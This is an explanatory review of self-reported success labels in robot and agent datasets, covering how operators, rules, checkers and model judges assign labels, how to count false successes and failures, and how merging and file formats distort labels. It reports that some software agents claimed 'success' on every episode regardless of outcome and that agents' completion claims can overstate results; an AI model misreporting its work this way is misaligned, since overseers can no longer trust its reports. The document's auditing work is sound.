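# Self-reported success labels in robot and agent datasets: how they are produced, how often they are wrong, and how to audit them

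## What is a self-reported success label, and when is it wrong?

A success label in a robot dataset or an agent's log records whether one attempt at a task succeeded. The attempt is called an episode (papers also write rollout, trajectory or run), and it lasts from when the robot or software agent starts the task to when it stops. A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A success label is self-reported when it comes from the party that made the attempt, meaning the robot (through its own check), its operator or the software agent.

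Most published comparisons of robots depend on success labels. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call success rate (the percentage of runs that succeeded) the dominant metric in the field and complain that many papers report it without defining success. The labels also affect training. In imitation learning, a robot's control program learns to copy recorded episodes, so a failed episode labeled as a success enters the training set as an example to follow, as Bedi (2026) points out in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*

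### From attempt to stored label

Suppose a robot is instructed to "put the cup on the shelf". Its policy, the trained program that turns camera images and sensor readings into motion, closes the gripper on the cup, carries it to the shelf, opens the gripper and withdraws the arm. The recording software stores the video, the joint positions and the commands. The record also needs a label for whether the attempt succeeded. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a collection of 3,718 real-robot episodes in which this field is called `success_class`. The label determines the reward, which is 1.0 on the last frame of every episode labelled successful and zero everywhere else. A learning algorithm that maximises this reward does not check whether the label is correct.

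The robot can fill in the field itself. Bedi simulates this with a simple rule that uses only proprioception, a robot's sensing of its own body, such as its joint positions and velocities, without cameras. For the cup, such a rule might require that the gripper closed on something, the arm reached the shelf and the gripper opened again, all of which can happen even if the cup ends up on the floor.

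Sometimes the operator fills in the success label. For *DROID* (2024), a large dataset from 50 data collectors at various research institutions, the person who collected each episode also marked whether it succeeded. An operator can at least see the cup, though perhaps not whether it is resting against the back wall or on top of a spoon.

If a language model controls the robot, its closing statement can become the label. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated household test in which the agent has to end each episode by reporting a status such as "success" or "fail". Scoring code then compares the report with a simulator state that the agent never sees. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that software agents make the same kind of statement in two forms, a closing message to a customer and a status field that the agent writes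 to a database. A completion claim is any such statement or final action that indicates the task is done. An agent can make one without assessing whether the task succeeded. Two of the four agent designs in Advani's database benchmark wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them from the analysis.

The robot's check, the operator's mark and the agent's claim are all self-reports. They can repeat an error made during the attempt because they may rely on the same evidence. For example, if the robot's estimate of the shelf's position is five centimetres off, the arm releases the cup in the wrong place, and the check, which uses the same estimate, records that the arm reached the right place. A person's label is a self-report if that person also drove the arm, but not if it comes from a colleague who scores the video later. Kress-Gazit and colleagues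 recommend giving these two roles to different people, partly because people who gather demonstrations know how to set up the scene in the robot's favour.

A label can also come from outside the attempt. In a simulator or a software environment, it often comes from a checker, which is hand-written code that reads the state of the environment and returns success or failure. A checker can read an object's exact coordinates in a simulator, but it tests only the conditions its programmer thought of. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 in which the checker returns failure even though the cup is on its coaster and the arm has moved away. The code treats the gripper as open only if the last command to it was above 0.8, and the command was 0.7. In another RoboTwin 2.0 task, the checker returns success while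 the robot is still holding a computer mouse above its mat, because the gripper has been commanded to open but its fingers have not yet moved.

The remaining candidate is a judge, a vision or language model that receives the instruction and a recording and answers whether the episode succeeded. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, note that researchers typically treat this answer as ground truth. When they read a judge's written reasoning, they found that it leaned towards "success" wherever the footage was ambiguous, which makes the judge less useful for finding false successes.

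So a label from an outside source avoids one cause of error but not others. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *No Free Checker*, which surveys roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour. Human verdicts best reflect what the task was meant to achieve, but they are expensive and can be inconsistent. Rules are reliable only where the written criteria and the state estimates fit the task, and the reliability of learned models depends on how well they generalise beyond their training data. An audit of labels therefore needs a reference outcome, meaning independent evidence of what happened, and the auditor has to defend that evidence too. Bedi keeps the label and the reference outcome strictly separate by taking the robot's flag from joint data and the reference outcome from the object's position in the simulator. On a physical robot, the reference outcome more often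 comes from a person looking at the scene or the video.

### False successes and false failures

Suppose the robot attempts the cup task 1,000 times and an auditor has a trustworthy reference outcome for every episode. The cup ends up on the shelf in 700 episodes, and 665 of those are labeled successes. In the other 300 it does not, but 150 of those are also labeled successes.

| | Labelled success | Labelled failure | Total |
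|---|---|---|---|
| Task achieved | 665 (correct) | 35 (false failures) | 700 |
| Task not achieved | 150 (false successes) | 150 (correct) | 300 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

A false success is an episode labeled as a success in which the task was not achieved, and a false failure is an episode labeled as a failure in which it was.

The literature has other names for false successes and false failures, and one of them, "silent failure", is used for both. Song and colleagues call a false success a "phantom success" and use "silent failure" for a false failure, where the robot did the task but was marked as failing. Advani and Bedi use "silent" for the opposite error, a failure recorded as a success, as does *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that produce computer-aided designs. A high "silent-failure rate" therefore means that the checker is too strict in Song's paper, but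 that the agent overclaims in the other papers. The terms "false success" and "false failure" are safer because they avoid this ambiguity.

The reported success rate in the example is 81.5%, because 815 episodes carry a success label. The true rate is 70%. The rates differ by only 11.5 points, although 18.5% of the labels are wrong, because 150 errors raise the reported rate and 35 lower it. Errors also partly cancelled in real data. When Song and colleagues repaired the RoboTwin checkers and rescored one policy's episodes, 5.2% of the episodes changed label, but the success rate fell by only 2.7 points.

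### One set of errors, three error rates

How common are the false successes? There are 150 of them, and three defensible percentages.

| Share of | Calculation | Rate | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled successes | 150 / 815 | 18.4% | How likely is a success label to be wrong? |
| True failures | 150 / 300 | 50% | How often does a failure get a success label? |
| All episodes | 150 / 1,000 | 15% | How much of the dataset is false success? |

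Published error rates use all three, often under the same name. Bedi reports a false-success rate of 47.6% for a simulated task in which a robot passes a cube from one arm to the other. The robot had flagged 500 episodes as successes, and 238 of them were failures. The test deliberately disturbed the scene to cause failures. Advani reports a similar rate, 48%, for retail customer-service agents, but the two rates aren't comparable because Advani's is a share of failed episodes. Across all of Advani's customer-service data, the 616 false successes make up 35.6% of the 1,730 failures and 6.2% of the 9,876 episodes.

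*Done Is Not Correct* reports the share of all attempts in which the agent declared the task done and produced a valid solid shape that failed at least one check. Chen and colleagues also divide by all episodes, but they count any report that conflicts with the hidden state as a "false report". Their rate therefore includes false reports that don't claim anything was completed, such as saying a lamp is off when it is on.

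The best denominator depends on the use. Someone training on the episodes labelled success needs the first, because it gives the error rate within the training set. *Done Is Not Correct* reports the complement of this error rate as "claim precision", the probability that an attempt passes given that the agent claimed it was done. In the cup example, claim precision is 665 out of 815, or 81.6%. But this number depends heavily on how good the robot is. If the labelling is just as reliable but a weak policy succeeds in only 100 of 1,000 episodes, the success labels cover 95 of the 100 successes and 450 of the 900 failures. The reported success rate is then 54.5%, the true rate is 10%, and 83% of the success labels are wrong, up from 18.4%.

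Two other figures, sensitivity and specificity, better describe the labelling separately from the robot's performance. Sensitivity is the share of true successes labelled as successes, 665 of 700 or 0.95. Specificity is the share of true failures labelled as failures, 150 of 300 or 0.50. Both are the same for the strong policy and the weak one, so any correction of a reported success rate starts from them. Some papers give the complements of these figures instead. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the built-in checks of one simulated kitchen benchmark accept 22.32% of failures and reject 37.16% of successes, giving a specificity of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.63.

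Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.725 for the cup labels. Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be high for a check that always guesses the most common outcome. A check that returned "success" for every episode here would be right 70% of the time, with a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 whatever the mix of successes and failures. Navasardyan and colleagues use balanced accuracy because that mix differs across their 14 data sources.

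Even sensitivity and specificity depend on the policy as well as the checker and the robot, because policies fail in different ways. Rates measured on one policy may therefore not apply to another. A cup that just misses the shelf, for example, is harder to label correctly than one left on the table. In a bell-pressing task, Song and colleagues found that the original checker returned success when the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. One policy never did that and kept all its successes under the repaired checker, while another policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%.

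### Wrong label or unsettled criterion

The example has assumed that every cup is clearly on the shelf or clearly off it, but the robot might leave one with a third of its base over the edge. If the operator marks this a success and a colleague would have marked it a failure, neither is wrong, because the instruction is ambiguous about such cases.

Even experts can disagree about whether a robot succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, set the cup down and tip it over. Two called the episode a failure and one a success. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a comparison of simulated and physical trials, human observers accepted a whiteboard as wiped once the writing appeared gone overall, even if faint marks remained. Lyu and colleagues point out that an instruction to place an object in a cabinet doesn't specify the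 target region, the tolerance or what has to support the object. A model that has only the instruction may fill such gaps with made-up requirements. The requirements their model generated sometimes included closing a cabinet door that had been open from the start.

Whether a success label is correct can also depend on when the outcome is judged. If the cup stands for half a second and then falls, an early check finds success and a later one finds failure. Song and colleagues judge an episode at the moment the benchmark labels it, so they count a success label as false if the object is still in the gripper. When they let ten such episodes continue, the object ended up in the right place in all ten. Their rule is reasonable, but a rule that judged the later state would count those ten labels as correct.

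Some datasets allow for outcomes between success and failure. *Rollout then Recycle* has a third class, "suboptimal", for 106 of its 3,118 policy episodes. The success rate is 23.2% if these count as failures and 26.6% if they count as successes. Chen and colleagues score each episode under both a tolerant and a strict test of the final state, which at least shows how much the results depend on the choice of test.

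Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose writing the success criterion before the trials, in enough detail to settle ambiguous outcomes, such as whether all the ice is in the sink and the cup is back on the table and upright. They want the person who designs the behaviour to write the criterion and someone else to apply it, because a second reader notices what it leaves out. For placing the cup on a shelf, the criterion might require that the whole base is on the shelf, the gripper is clear, and the cup is still upright after a stated number of seconds. A written criterion reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. Lyu and colleagues had a written rubric, and their second annotator still differed from the first on 4.6% of 1,000 episodes. An error rate of that size is therefore weak evidence of wrong labels if the audit relies on one person's verdicts.

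When the success criterion is unsettled, the choice of reading can change the error rates substantially. Suppose the cup overhangs the edge in 40 of the 665 correctly labelled successes, and the team now adopts the strict reading, which counts those episodes as failures. The true success rate drops from 70% to 66%. False successes rise from 150 to 190, which is 23.3% of labelled successes and 56% of failures, even though the episodes and their labels are the same. Until someone writes the criterion down, an auditor can list those 40 episodes as unresolved but has no grounds for calling them errors.

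## How do robot datasets get their success labels?

Many robot datasets come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm through each task. The simplest way to label such an episode is to ask that person whether the task succeeded. For *DROID*, each collector listed possible tasks for the scene, and a program picked one at random for each episode. The program stored the collector's success mark with the episode's metadata. Collectors marked about 76,000 episodes as successes and about 16,000 as "not successful". The release includes both groups, but DROID's stated size counts only the successes.

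DROID collectors have a good view of the outcome because they work next to the robot and know what they meant by the task they typed. They have a weaker sense of contact because they steer with handheld virtual-reality controllers, so they mostly have to judge by eye whether a plug has gone all the way in. Crowd workers later wrote up to three instructions for each episode, and the collector's label may not match the new wording. Suppose a collector tried to put a cup in the back corner of a shelf, left it elsewhere on the shelf, and marked a failure. If a worker then wrote "put the cup on the shelf", the stored label would be a false failure, even though the collector labeled the original task correctly.

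In *RH20T* (Fang, Fang and colleagues, 2023), the volunteers who operated the robot recorded when each attempt ended and rated it from 0 to 9. A 0 means that the robot entered an emergency state, for example after a hard collision, and a 1 means that the task failed. Ratings from 2 to 9 measure how well the volunteer thought the manipulation went. The volunteers controlled the robot with a haptic device, which reproduces the forces on the robot at the operator's hand, so they could feel some contacts that are hard to see. But each rating is one person's impression, and different volunteers may rate similar attempts differently. Tens of volunteers took part, with less than an hour of training on average.

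Fang and colleagues put the ratio of successes to failures at about 10 to 1. In the part of RH20T that Navasardyan and colleagues could use for *FailBench*, their benchmark of judges, there were 11,633 successes and 838 failures, or nearly 14 to 1. Another 154 attempts had no usable label. (RH20T's advertised size of 110,000 counts each camera's recording separately. The DROID team put the number of distinct attempts at about 13,000.)

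The person who labels an episode need not be the one who controlled the robot. In ArmnetBench, a test of seven policies on low-cost arms, the policies control the arms and an on-site operator scores each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. This is closer to an outside label than to a self-report, and the operator can still inspect the table in person. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), people teleoperated the robots, and separate quality-control staff checked each video against twelve criteria, which cover unintended contact, irregular motion and sensor faults as well as task failure. These reviewers have no stake in the attempt, but they see only what the cameras recorded and have to guess the outcome if, for example, the arm blocked the view of a cup as it was released.

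### Rules and simulator tests

None of the public datasets discussed here documents a rule like the one Bedi simulated, which labels an episode from the robot's own gripper and joint readings. A six-centimetre gap between the fingers is consistent with holding the cup, but the gripper may instead be holding the box next to it. Once the gripper opens, the readings give no information about the object. Sensor readings are better evidence for RH20T's rating of 0, because a hard collision shows up in the measured forces.

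A scripted check at the end of the episode can do better if it has the object's position. In PushT, a simulated task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, computes PushT's labels when it converts the data to its own format. A copy of the conversion code hosted by D-Robotics counts a state as a success if the share of the target covered by the block exceeds a threshold. The reward is that share divided by the threshold, capped at 1. The rule uses the block's exact position but ignores everything else, such as whether the robot is still pushing. Unlike with an operator's mark, anyone who prefers a stricter threshold can recompute every label from the stored states.

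Time limits are end-of-episode rules too. PhAIL records a Franka arm moving items from one bin to another, and 61 of the 67 PhAIL failures in *FailBench* are timeouts. A robot that times out gets a failure label whether it needed five more seconds or never found the item.

In simulation, developers can also use the success test to decide which episodes to keep. MimicGen starts from a small set of human demonstrations, adapts them to new object positions and replays them in a simulator. It keeps only the attempts that pass the task's success test, so the label is the condition for entering the dataset. Wan and colleagues class MimicGen among the rule-based checks of task success, and note that true-or-false tests of the final state are available only in simulation. Like any checker, such a test covers only the conditions its programmer wrote into it. (A later section covers how often these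 tests are wrong.)

Filtering can also apply to human demonstrations. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built RBM-1M, a merged collection of just over a million trajectories, to train a model that scores a robot's progress from video. According to the paper's appendix, they replayed the demonstrations that came from LIBERO, a simulated household benchmark, and removed those that did not succeed on replay. A demonstration that worked when the operator recorded it may still fail on replay, so the filter selects for recorded actions that work a second time.

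A dataset that publishes only its successes is harder to audit. An auditor can still estimate what share of the success labels are wrong. But the episodes that the success test rejected are missing, including any it rejected wrongly, so the auditor can't calculate the test's sensitivity or specificity from the released data.

### Labels from a model when nobody is watching

When a robot collects data without supervision, nobody is there to record whether it succeeded. SOAR was collected this way. A vision-language model guided the robot's attempts, and a vision-language model also labelled them as successes or failures. *Robometer*'s appendix calls these labels "quite noisy" and reports that some tasks were impossible in the scene, some were already under way in the first frame, and some attempts were mislabelled.

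To clean SOAR, Liang and colleagues gave a second model, the small open-weight Qwen3-VL-4B, the first, middle and last frame of each episode. They tuned the prompt on a small hand-checked set. The second model rejected 45% of the trajectories. That figure includes impossible and unrelated tasks, and the second model also makes mistakes, so it isn't SOAR's error rate. With only three still frames, the model can see that there is no cup in the scene, but not that the robot knocked a cup over and stood it up again between frames.

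AutoEval, which tests robot policies automatically at two robot stations, also detects success without a person. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the AutoEval paper compares the whole system's results with human evaluation but does not separately evaluate the classifier that assigns the labels. False successes and false failures partly cancel in a success rate, so agreement on success rates is weak evidence that the individual labels are correct.

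As a precaution, Liang and colleagues used SOAR and AutoEval only to build pairs of attempts from which their model had to pick the better one, and not to teach it when a task is finished. This avoids the problem that recordings often continue after the task is over. It protects less against wrong labels, because a failure labelled as a success would reverse the correct order of a pair.

Even a very accurate vision model works only from images. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability and may miss a failure until it becomes visible. The model can now also label new data. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a setting that returns 1.0 if the model's estimated probability of success at the last frame is above a threshold, and 0.0 otherwise. Someone who stores only the 1.0 loses the probability and the threshold, and later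 users may be unable to tell it from a label entered by an operator.

### Labels fixed before anyone looks

Some failure labels follow from how the episode was made. In REFLECT, one of the sources for *FailBench*, a real arm runs a script that determines the outcome in advance. For another source, researchers took successful BridgeData V2 recordings and altered or reversed the motion, so that the arm ends up with the wrong object or leaves the right one in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues produced 1,473 failures in LIBERO by replaying good demonstrations with random noise added to each action.

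RoboReward, a dataset for training reward models, creates failure examples by keeping a video of a success and changing its instruction. If the video shows a robot putting a cup on a shelf, a vision-language model might write the instruction "put the cup in the sink", which turns the success into a failure without running the robot again. The labels are whole-number scores from 1 to 5. This method assumes that the original attempt succeeded and that it doesn't satisfy the new instruction. No robot or operator has to check the scene again, so an error in either assumption enters the data uncorrected.

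A label can also record the outcome the collector planned. Liang and colleagues recorded their own test episodes at several universities, and the data on Hugging Face have a `quality_label` field with the values success, suboptimal and failure. According to the appendix, the team collected at least two trajectories "for each quality label" for two of the robots. This suggests that the collectors chose the label first and then produced an episode to match. A planned failure that accidentally succeeded would keep the wrong label unless someone checked it. Navasardyan and colleagues found no documentation of human verification for these labels, so they listed the origin of the failures as "undocumented" and reviewed the pool of 257 clips themselves before using it.

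### Where the label goes in the file

Neither of the two common file formats for robot data guarantees a field for a success label. Google Research's *RLDS* (2021) stores an episode as a sequence of steps, each with an observation, an action, a reward, and flags for whether it is the first or last step. Another flag, `is_terminal`, marks a final state. According to the copy of the RLDS instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an episode that ends with this flag set to false was cut short. An episode can also reach a final state through failure, for example when the robot drops a cup, so the flag does not record success.

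People who convert demonstrations to RLDS conventionally put a reward of 1 on the final step, so a demonstration that nobody labelled counts as a success by default. DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* lists no success field. It describes the reward as "1 on final step for demos" and `is_terminal` as true for demonstrations. The same description of the reward appears in TensorFlow's *austin buds dataset converted externally to rlds*, its *stanford hydra dataset converted externally to rlds*, and its entry for a dataset from an xArm robot. The default comes from the conversions, since RLDS itself makes the reward optional. It also conflicts with the RLDS instructions, which call the reward "meaningless" on a step where `is_terminal` is true, because these datasets put the 1 on that step.

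DROID's page does not specify what reward a failed episode gets, but the file paths record the operator's label. The raw data sit in folders whose path contains the word "success" or "failure", and every RLDS episode stores the path to its original file. A page on Hugging Face explains how to match RLDS episodes to the raw data. The stored path may therefore be the most reliable record of the label in the RLDS version of DROID.

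LeRobot's format raises the same problem. NVIDIA's 2026 conversion of *DROID* is split into two datasets, with 57,639 episodes in a folder called `success/` and 14,268 in one called `failure/`. The tables inside have columns for the arm's position, its commands and the time, but none for success, reward or termination. Anyone who combines the folders without adding a column for success loses the label. The failures also have only 52 distinct task entries, compared with 53,086 for the successes, so most failed episodes seem to lack an instruction of their own. Without one, a reviewer rechecking a failure can't judge from the video whether the robot did what it was told.

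Other LeRobot versions handle the label differently. An unofficial conversion of one part of RH20T, *rh20t_cfg4* on Hugging Face, keeps the volunteer's grade in a field called `meta.rating`, so the format can carry a label if the person converting the data adds one. In a guide to training the robot model openpi, copied on Hugging Face, the user downloads an example from DROID's success folder and then converts it. The operator's mark then affects which episodes enter the dataset, even if no column records it. A community page on Hugging Face gives the size of another version, `lerobot/droid_1.0.1`, as 95,658 episodes. That is more than the paper's successes and failures combined, so the episodes are almost certainly not all successful demonstrations.

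### What merging does to the labels

Researchers often combine datasets because no single one covers enough robots and tasks, and they then have to put the labels on the same scale. The table compares how labels from five sources were handled in two merged collections, RBM-1M and *FailBench*. In one of the five sources, RoboArena, several laboratories test policies on DROID's hardware and people score the attempts.

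| Source and original label | In RBM-1M | In *FailBench* |
|---|---|---|
| RH20T: rating from 0 to 9 | Filtering rules do not mention the rating | 0 and 1 become failure, 2 to 9 become success |
| RoboReward: score from 1 to 5 | Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 5 becomes success, 2 and 3 become failure, 4 dropped |
| RoboArena: partial progress from 0 to 1 | Used to order pairs of attempts | Successes, plus failures that got about a quarter or half of the way |
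| ArmnetBench: successful, suboptimal or failed | Not included | Suboptimal dropped |
| SOAR: a model's success or failure | 45% filtered out, the rest used in pairs | Not included |

Reducing a grade to pass or fail hides differences that the original labeller recorded. In *FailBench*, RH20T episodes that the volunteer rated 2 and 9 are both successes, and a hard collision and a simple miss are both failures. This is sensible for a benchmark that measures only task success, but less suitable for imitation learning, where a developer may want to copy the 9 and not the 2. Detail is also lost from BotFails, whose annotators marked each video frame as normal or anomalous. Navasardyan and colleagues count an episode as a failure if any frame is anomalous, so a robot that slipped, recovered and finished the task would be labelled a failure.

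Dropping a middle tier, by contrast, removes the episodes on which labellers are most likely to disagree. Navasardyan and colleagues excluded ArmnetBench's suboptimal attempts and RoboReward's 4s as ambiguous. From ArmnetBench they used only the policy with the highest success rate, which left 174 failures and 171 successes to sample from. They also excluded 600 demonstrations that had no outcome label, which the convention in the RLDS conversions would have counted as successes. These decisions were careful, but they mean that a judge's accuracy is measured on fairly clear cases, while a robot in use will also produce ambiguous ones, such as a cup left hanging over the edge of a shelf.

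The two collections can treat the same clip differently. A RoboReward score of 4 means the task is nearly complete. Rescaling the scores evenly would give such a clip 0.75 in RBM-1M, while *FailBench* leaves it out. If a third team then counted every RBM-1M clip above 0.5 as a success, it would include this one, although the original label rated it short of success.

RBM-1M's largest assumption is that its demonstrations succeeded. Leaving aside the RoboReward clips, about 801,000 of its 1,059,370 entries (roughly three quarters) come from datasets that Liang and colleagues describe as containing only successful trajectories by competent operators. DROID is one of these datasets, but the appendix does not mention the 16,000 or so episodes that DROID's own collectors marked as unsuccessful. If the team loaded a version that included those episodes, it labeled them as successes. For most of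 the other datasets in this group, "success" may mean only that someone chose to keep the recording.

Merging can also spread one label across several entries. Liang and colleagues took 34,098 long recordings from the AgiBot World dataset, such as a robot putting all the oranges in a basket, and added the shorter skills within them, such as picking up one orange, as separate entries. They treat all 216,911 resulting entries as successes, so one wrongly included long recording can introduce several wrong labels.

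For the datasets that teach their model when a task is finished, the team also needed to know at which frame success begins, because operators often keep recording while the arm returns to its resting position. For each dataset, they watched ten randomly chosen episodes, marked the frame at which the task was complete, and set a cutoff by which nine of the ten were finished, which they then applied to the whole dataset. In DROID, the cutoff falls at 95% of an episode's length, and every frame after it gets the label "success". This took about two minutes per dataset. The shortcut is reasonable for training a model, but it means that nobody checked the outcome of most of the episodes labeled this way.

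## How often are the flags in robot datasets wrong, and do the robot's sensors show it?

Nobody seems to have measured how often the success labels in a major robot dataset are wrong. Bedi points out that Open X-Embodiment, BridgeData V2, DROID and LeRobot's reference datasets all come without a measure of annotation quality. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million real-robot demonstrations from many laboratories, and BridgeData V2 is a large collection recorded on one type of arm. Someone may have rechecked a small part of these collections, but none has a well-known error rate.

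Only partial checks exist for real robots. They show what kinds of error occur but are a poor guide to how common those errors are.

### Partial checks on real robots

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) has the most specific list of corrections. It compares four robot policies on a low-cost arm that has to pick up a ball and deliver it. People scored the trials on a sheet. The team later reviewed 28 episodes in which the recordings contradicted the score or left it in doubt, and changed the score for 27 of them.

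Sixteen episodes had their labels changed from success to failure. In six of these, the gripper still held the ball at the 30-second limit. In four, the ball never left its starting position or the arm only knocked it aside. In two, the grip failed, and in another four, the arm never moved. Six other episodes changed from failure to success because the video or camera data showed that the arm had delivered the ball. The last five stayed failures but got a different failure type.

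Some of these errors are probably clerical, since it is hard to see how anyone could watch a motionless arm and judge it a success. Ten of the 27 changes form five pairs of neighbouring rows, in which the scorer had entered a result one row off or swapped two labels. Swapping a success and a failure leaves the success rate unchanged, so the mistake would not show in the totals. The team reviewed only episodes that already looked suspicious, so 27 out of 28 is not an error rate for the whole dataset.

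RH20T also contains recordings in which the arm does not move. *Robometer* removed these when preparing the dataset for its own collection, along with others that seemed to be several demonstrations joined together. A single instruction and a single label can't correctly describe a joined recording, even if every task in it succeeded.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) comes closest to comparing a sensor-based rule with a person's count on a real robot. In its bin-to-bin task, a policy or a human controls the arm as it moves spoons, towels, scissors or batteries. After each episode, the operator logs how many items reached the target bin, and a program makes a separate count from the gripper's readings. The program looks for moments when the gripper opens after holding something for long enough, and for accidental drops, in which the fingers go from a holding width to fully closed. It classifies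 each event using details such as the arm's position and how far it had moved.

The program's count matched the operator's in 573 of 995 episodes, or 58%. This understates agreement on single items, because an episode contains about 4.4 placements on average and a disagreement over one of them is enough to make the counts differ. If the disagreements were independent, 58% agreement on episodes would correspond to roughly 88% agreement on single items.

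Nobody established which count was right in the other 42% of episodes, so that figure isn't the program's error rate either. One reviewer watched video of those 422 episodes, but only to mark when each placement happened, and the operator's count stayed in the data. The reviewer also knew which policy was running and mostly confirmed events that the program had proposed. Even the 573 matches may include errors, since the program could miss one good placement, count one bad one, and still reach the same total. An audit needs a count that doesn't depend on the gripper or the operator, and the weight sensors that Arkhangelskiy plans to put in the bins for later releases would provide one.

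Two teams that build tests for AI judges have also had people check labels. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set of 2,831 real-robot episodes whose progress scores people verified. This makes the test set more trustworthy, but it tells us little about the datasets the videos came from. Lee and colleagues used the rewritten instructions described earlier and also created failures by cutting successful videos short. A corrected score might therefore reflect a badly generated instruction rather than a mistake by the original operator.

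For *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues picked about a quarter of the 2,197 samples at random and inspected them by hand. They replaced any sample whose label was wrong or ambiguous with another from the same source. Because the choice was random, the inspected quarter should be typical of the rest, so the three quarters that nobody inspected in this round probably still contain wrong and ambiguous labels at about the rate the team found. The number of replacements would overstate the number of wrong labels, since it includes ambiguous ones.

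### False successes in a simulated test

Bedi's simulation is the most controlled evidence on this kind of error, but its question is narrower. It tests whether a robot's own joint data is enough to overturn a wrong success flag, or whether that takes a camera.

The test uses two tasks for a simulated ALOHA, a robot with two arms. They are the cube transfer mentioned earlier and peg insertion, in which the robot has to fit a peg into a socket. A scripted controller performs both tasks competently if nothing disturbs it. Bedi causes failures by shifting and rotating the object slightly and varying its friction, and the simulated physics then determines the outcome. These failures are harder to produce than good episodes relabelled as failures, but a detector trained on relabelled episodes could learn the relabelling rule and nothing about what a failure looks like.

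The success flag comes from proprioception, and the true outcome comes from the object's position in the simulator, which the detectors have no access to. Bedi kept only the episodes flagged as successes, 500 for each task.

| | Cube transfer | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as success | 500 | 500 |
| Task achieved | 262 | 341 |
| False successes | 238 (47.6%) | 159 (31.8%) |
| Shift of the object | 1.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
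| Rotation of the object | 15° | 5° |
| Range of friction | 0.15 to 0.9 | 0.15 to 0.9 |

Most of the cube failures were misplaced cubes, with a few drops. In every peg failure, the peg ended up unseated near the socket.

These rates are not estimates for real datasets. Larger shifts would probably have produced more failures and smaller ones fewer. The flag is also a deliberately simple rule, and a stricter one would have marked fewer failures as successes. The comparison between the tasks means little because the cube's shift and rotation settings were three times the peg's. The data contain only flagged successes, so the flag's sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated.

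### What the joints and the camera reveal

Bedi trained two detectors to separate the true successes from the false ones. The joint detector uses 39 numbers: the typical speed, peak speed and variation in speed over the whole episode, for each of the arms' twelve joints and for all twelve together. The camera detector uses the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in the final image, where a program finds the object by its colour. Both detectors are sets of decision trees, and Bedi tested them on 150 episodes per task that were not used in training. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and the size of the test set.

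| Task | Data used | False successes caught | True successes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joints | 69 of 71 (97%) | 2 of 79 |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 70 of 71 (99%) | 1 of 79 |
| Peg insertion | Joints | 31 of 48 (65%) | 19 of 102 |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 45 of 48 (94%) | 1 of 102 |

For the cube, the camera catches just one more false success than the joints. For the peg, the difference is much larger. Filtering a training set with the joint detector would leave 100 episodes, 17 of them false successes, and discard 19 good ones. Filtering with the camera would leave 104 episodes, 3 of them false successes, and discard 1 good one. The peg test has only 48 false successes, so the percentages caught are rough. The 95% intervals are about 50% to 77% for the joint detector and about 83% to 98% for the camera detector. These don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely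 to be due to chance in the choice of test episodes.

Bedi's explanation is that the cube failures change the weight the arm carries, which alters its motion. A peg that stops just outside its socket has little effect on the motion. The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the joint detector is catching ordinary failures that a better flag could have caught. The peg task is closer to the problem that worries people who clean datasets, where the motion looks normal and only the outcome is wrong.

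### Why the joint results are probably too good

Bedi calls the 97% and 65% optimistic upper bounds, mainly because the simulated sensors have no noise. To see how much this matters, it helps to look at how far apart the true and false successes really are. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Bedi divided the cube episodes into windows of 100 time steps and compared a summary of joint velocity:

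| Time steps | Average, true successes | Average, false successes | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.8598 | 0.8608 | 0.987 |
| 100 to 200 | 0.2002 | 0.1929 | 0.993 |

In the first window, the averages differ by only about 0.001. The d is 0.99, which usually counts as a large effect, because the spread among episodes within each group is also about 0.001. If a real sensor added random error with a spread of 0.01 to this measure, the d would fall to about 0.1, and the two groups would be almost impossible to tell apart.

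The argument is weaker for the second window. Bedi describes the differences as around one part in a thousand, but in this window the difference is 0.0073 on an average of 0.2, or nearly 4%. With the same added error of 0.01, d would still be about 0.6. How much error a real robot would add to these summaries is a separate question, because random errors in single readings partly average out over 100 steps. Bedi did not rerun the detectors with noise, so the claim that noise would hide most of the signal is reasonable but untested.

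The controller is another reason for caution, because in the peg task it steers towards the peg's true position, which a real robot would have to estimate. When Bedi shifts the peg, the arm's path changes to follow it, and the size of the shift also affects whether the insertion works. A detector can therefore predict failure from how far the path shifts, without any sign of the failure itself. The results over time fit this explanation, since true and false successes differ in every window of the peg task, with a d above 1.3 even in the first 100 steps, when the robot has presumably not yet tried to insert anything. A learned policy might not adjust its path in the same way, so the 65% could rise or fall.

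All the results also come from a single random seed, so it is unclear how much they would vary with different episodes or a different split into training and test data. Bedi also added force data to the joint detector and found no measurable difference. This is surprising for an insertion task, where one might expect contact forces to reveal a jammed peg, but the finding covers only this simulator and a few failure types.

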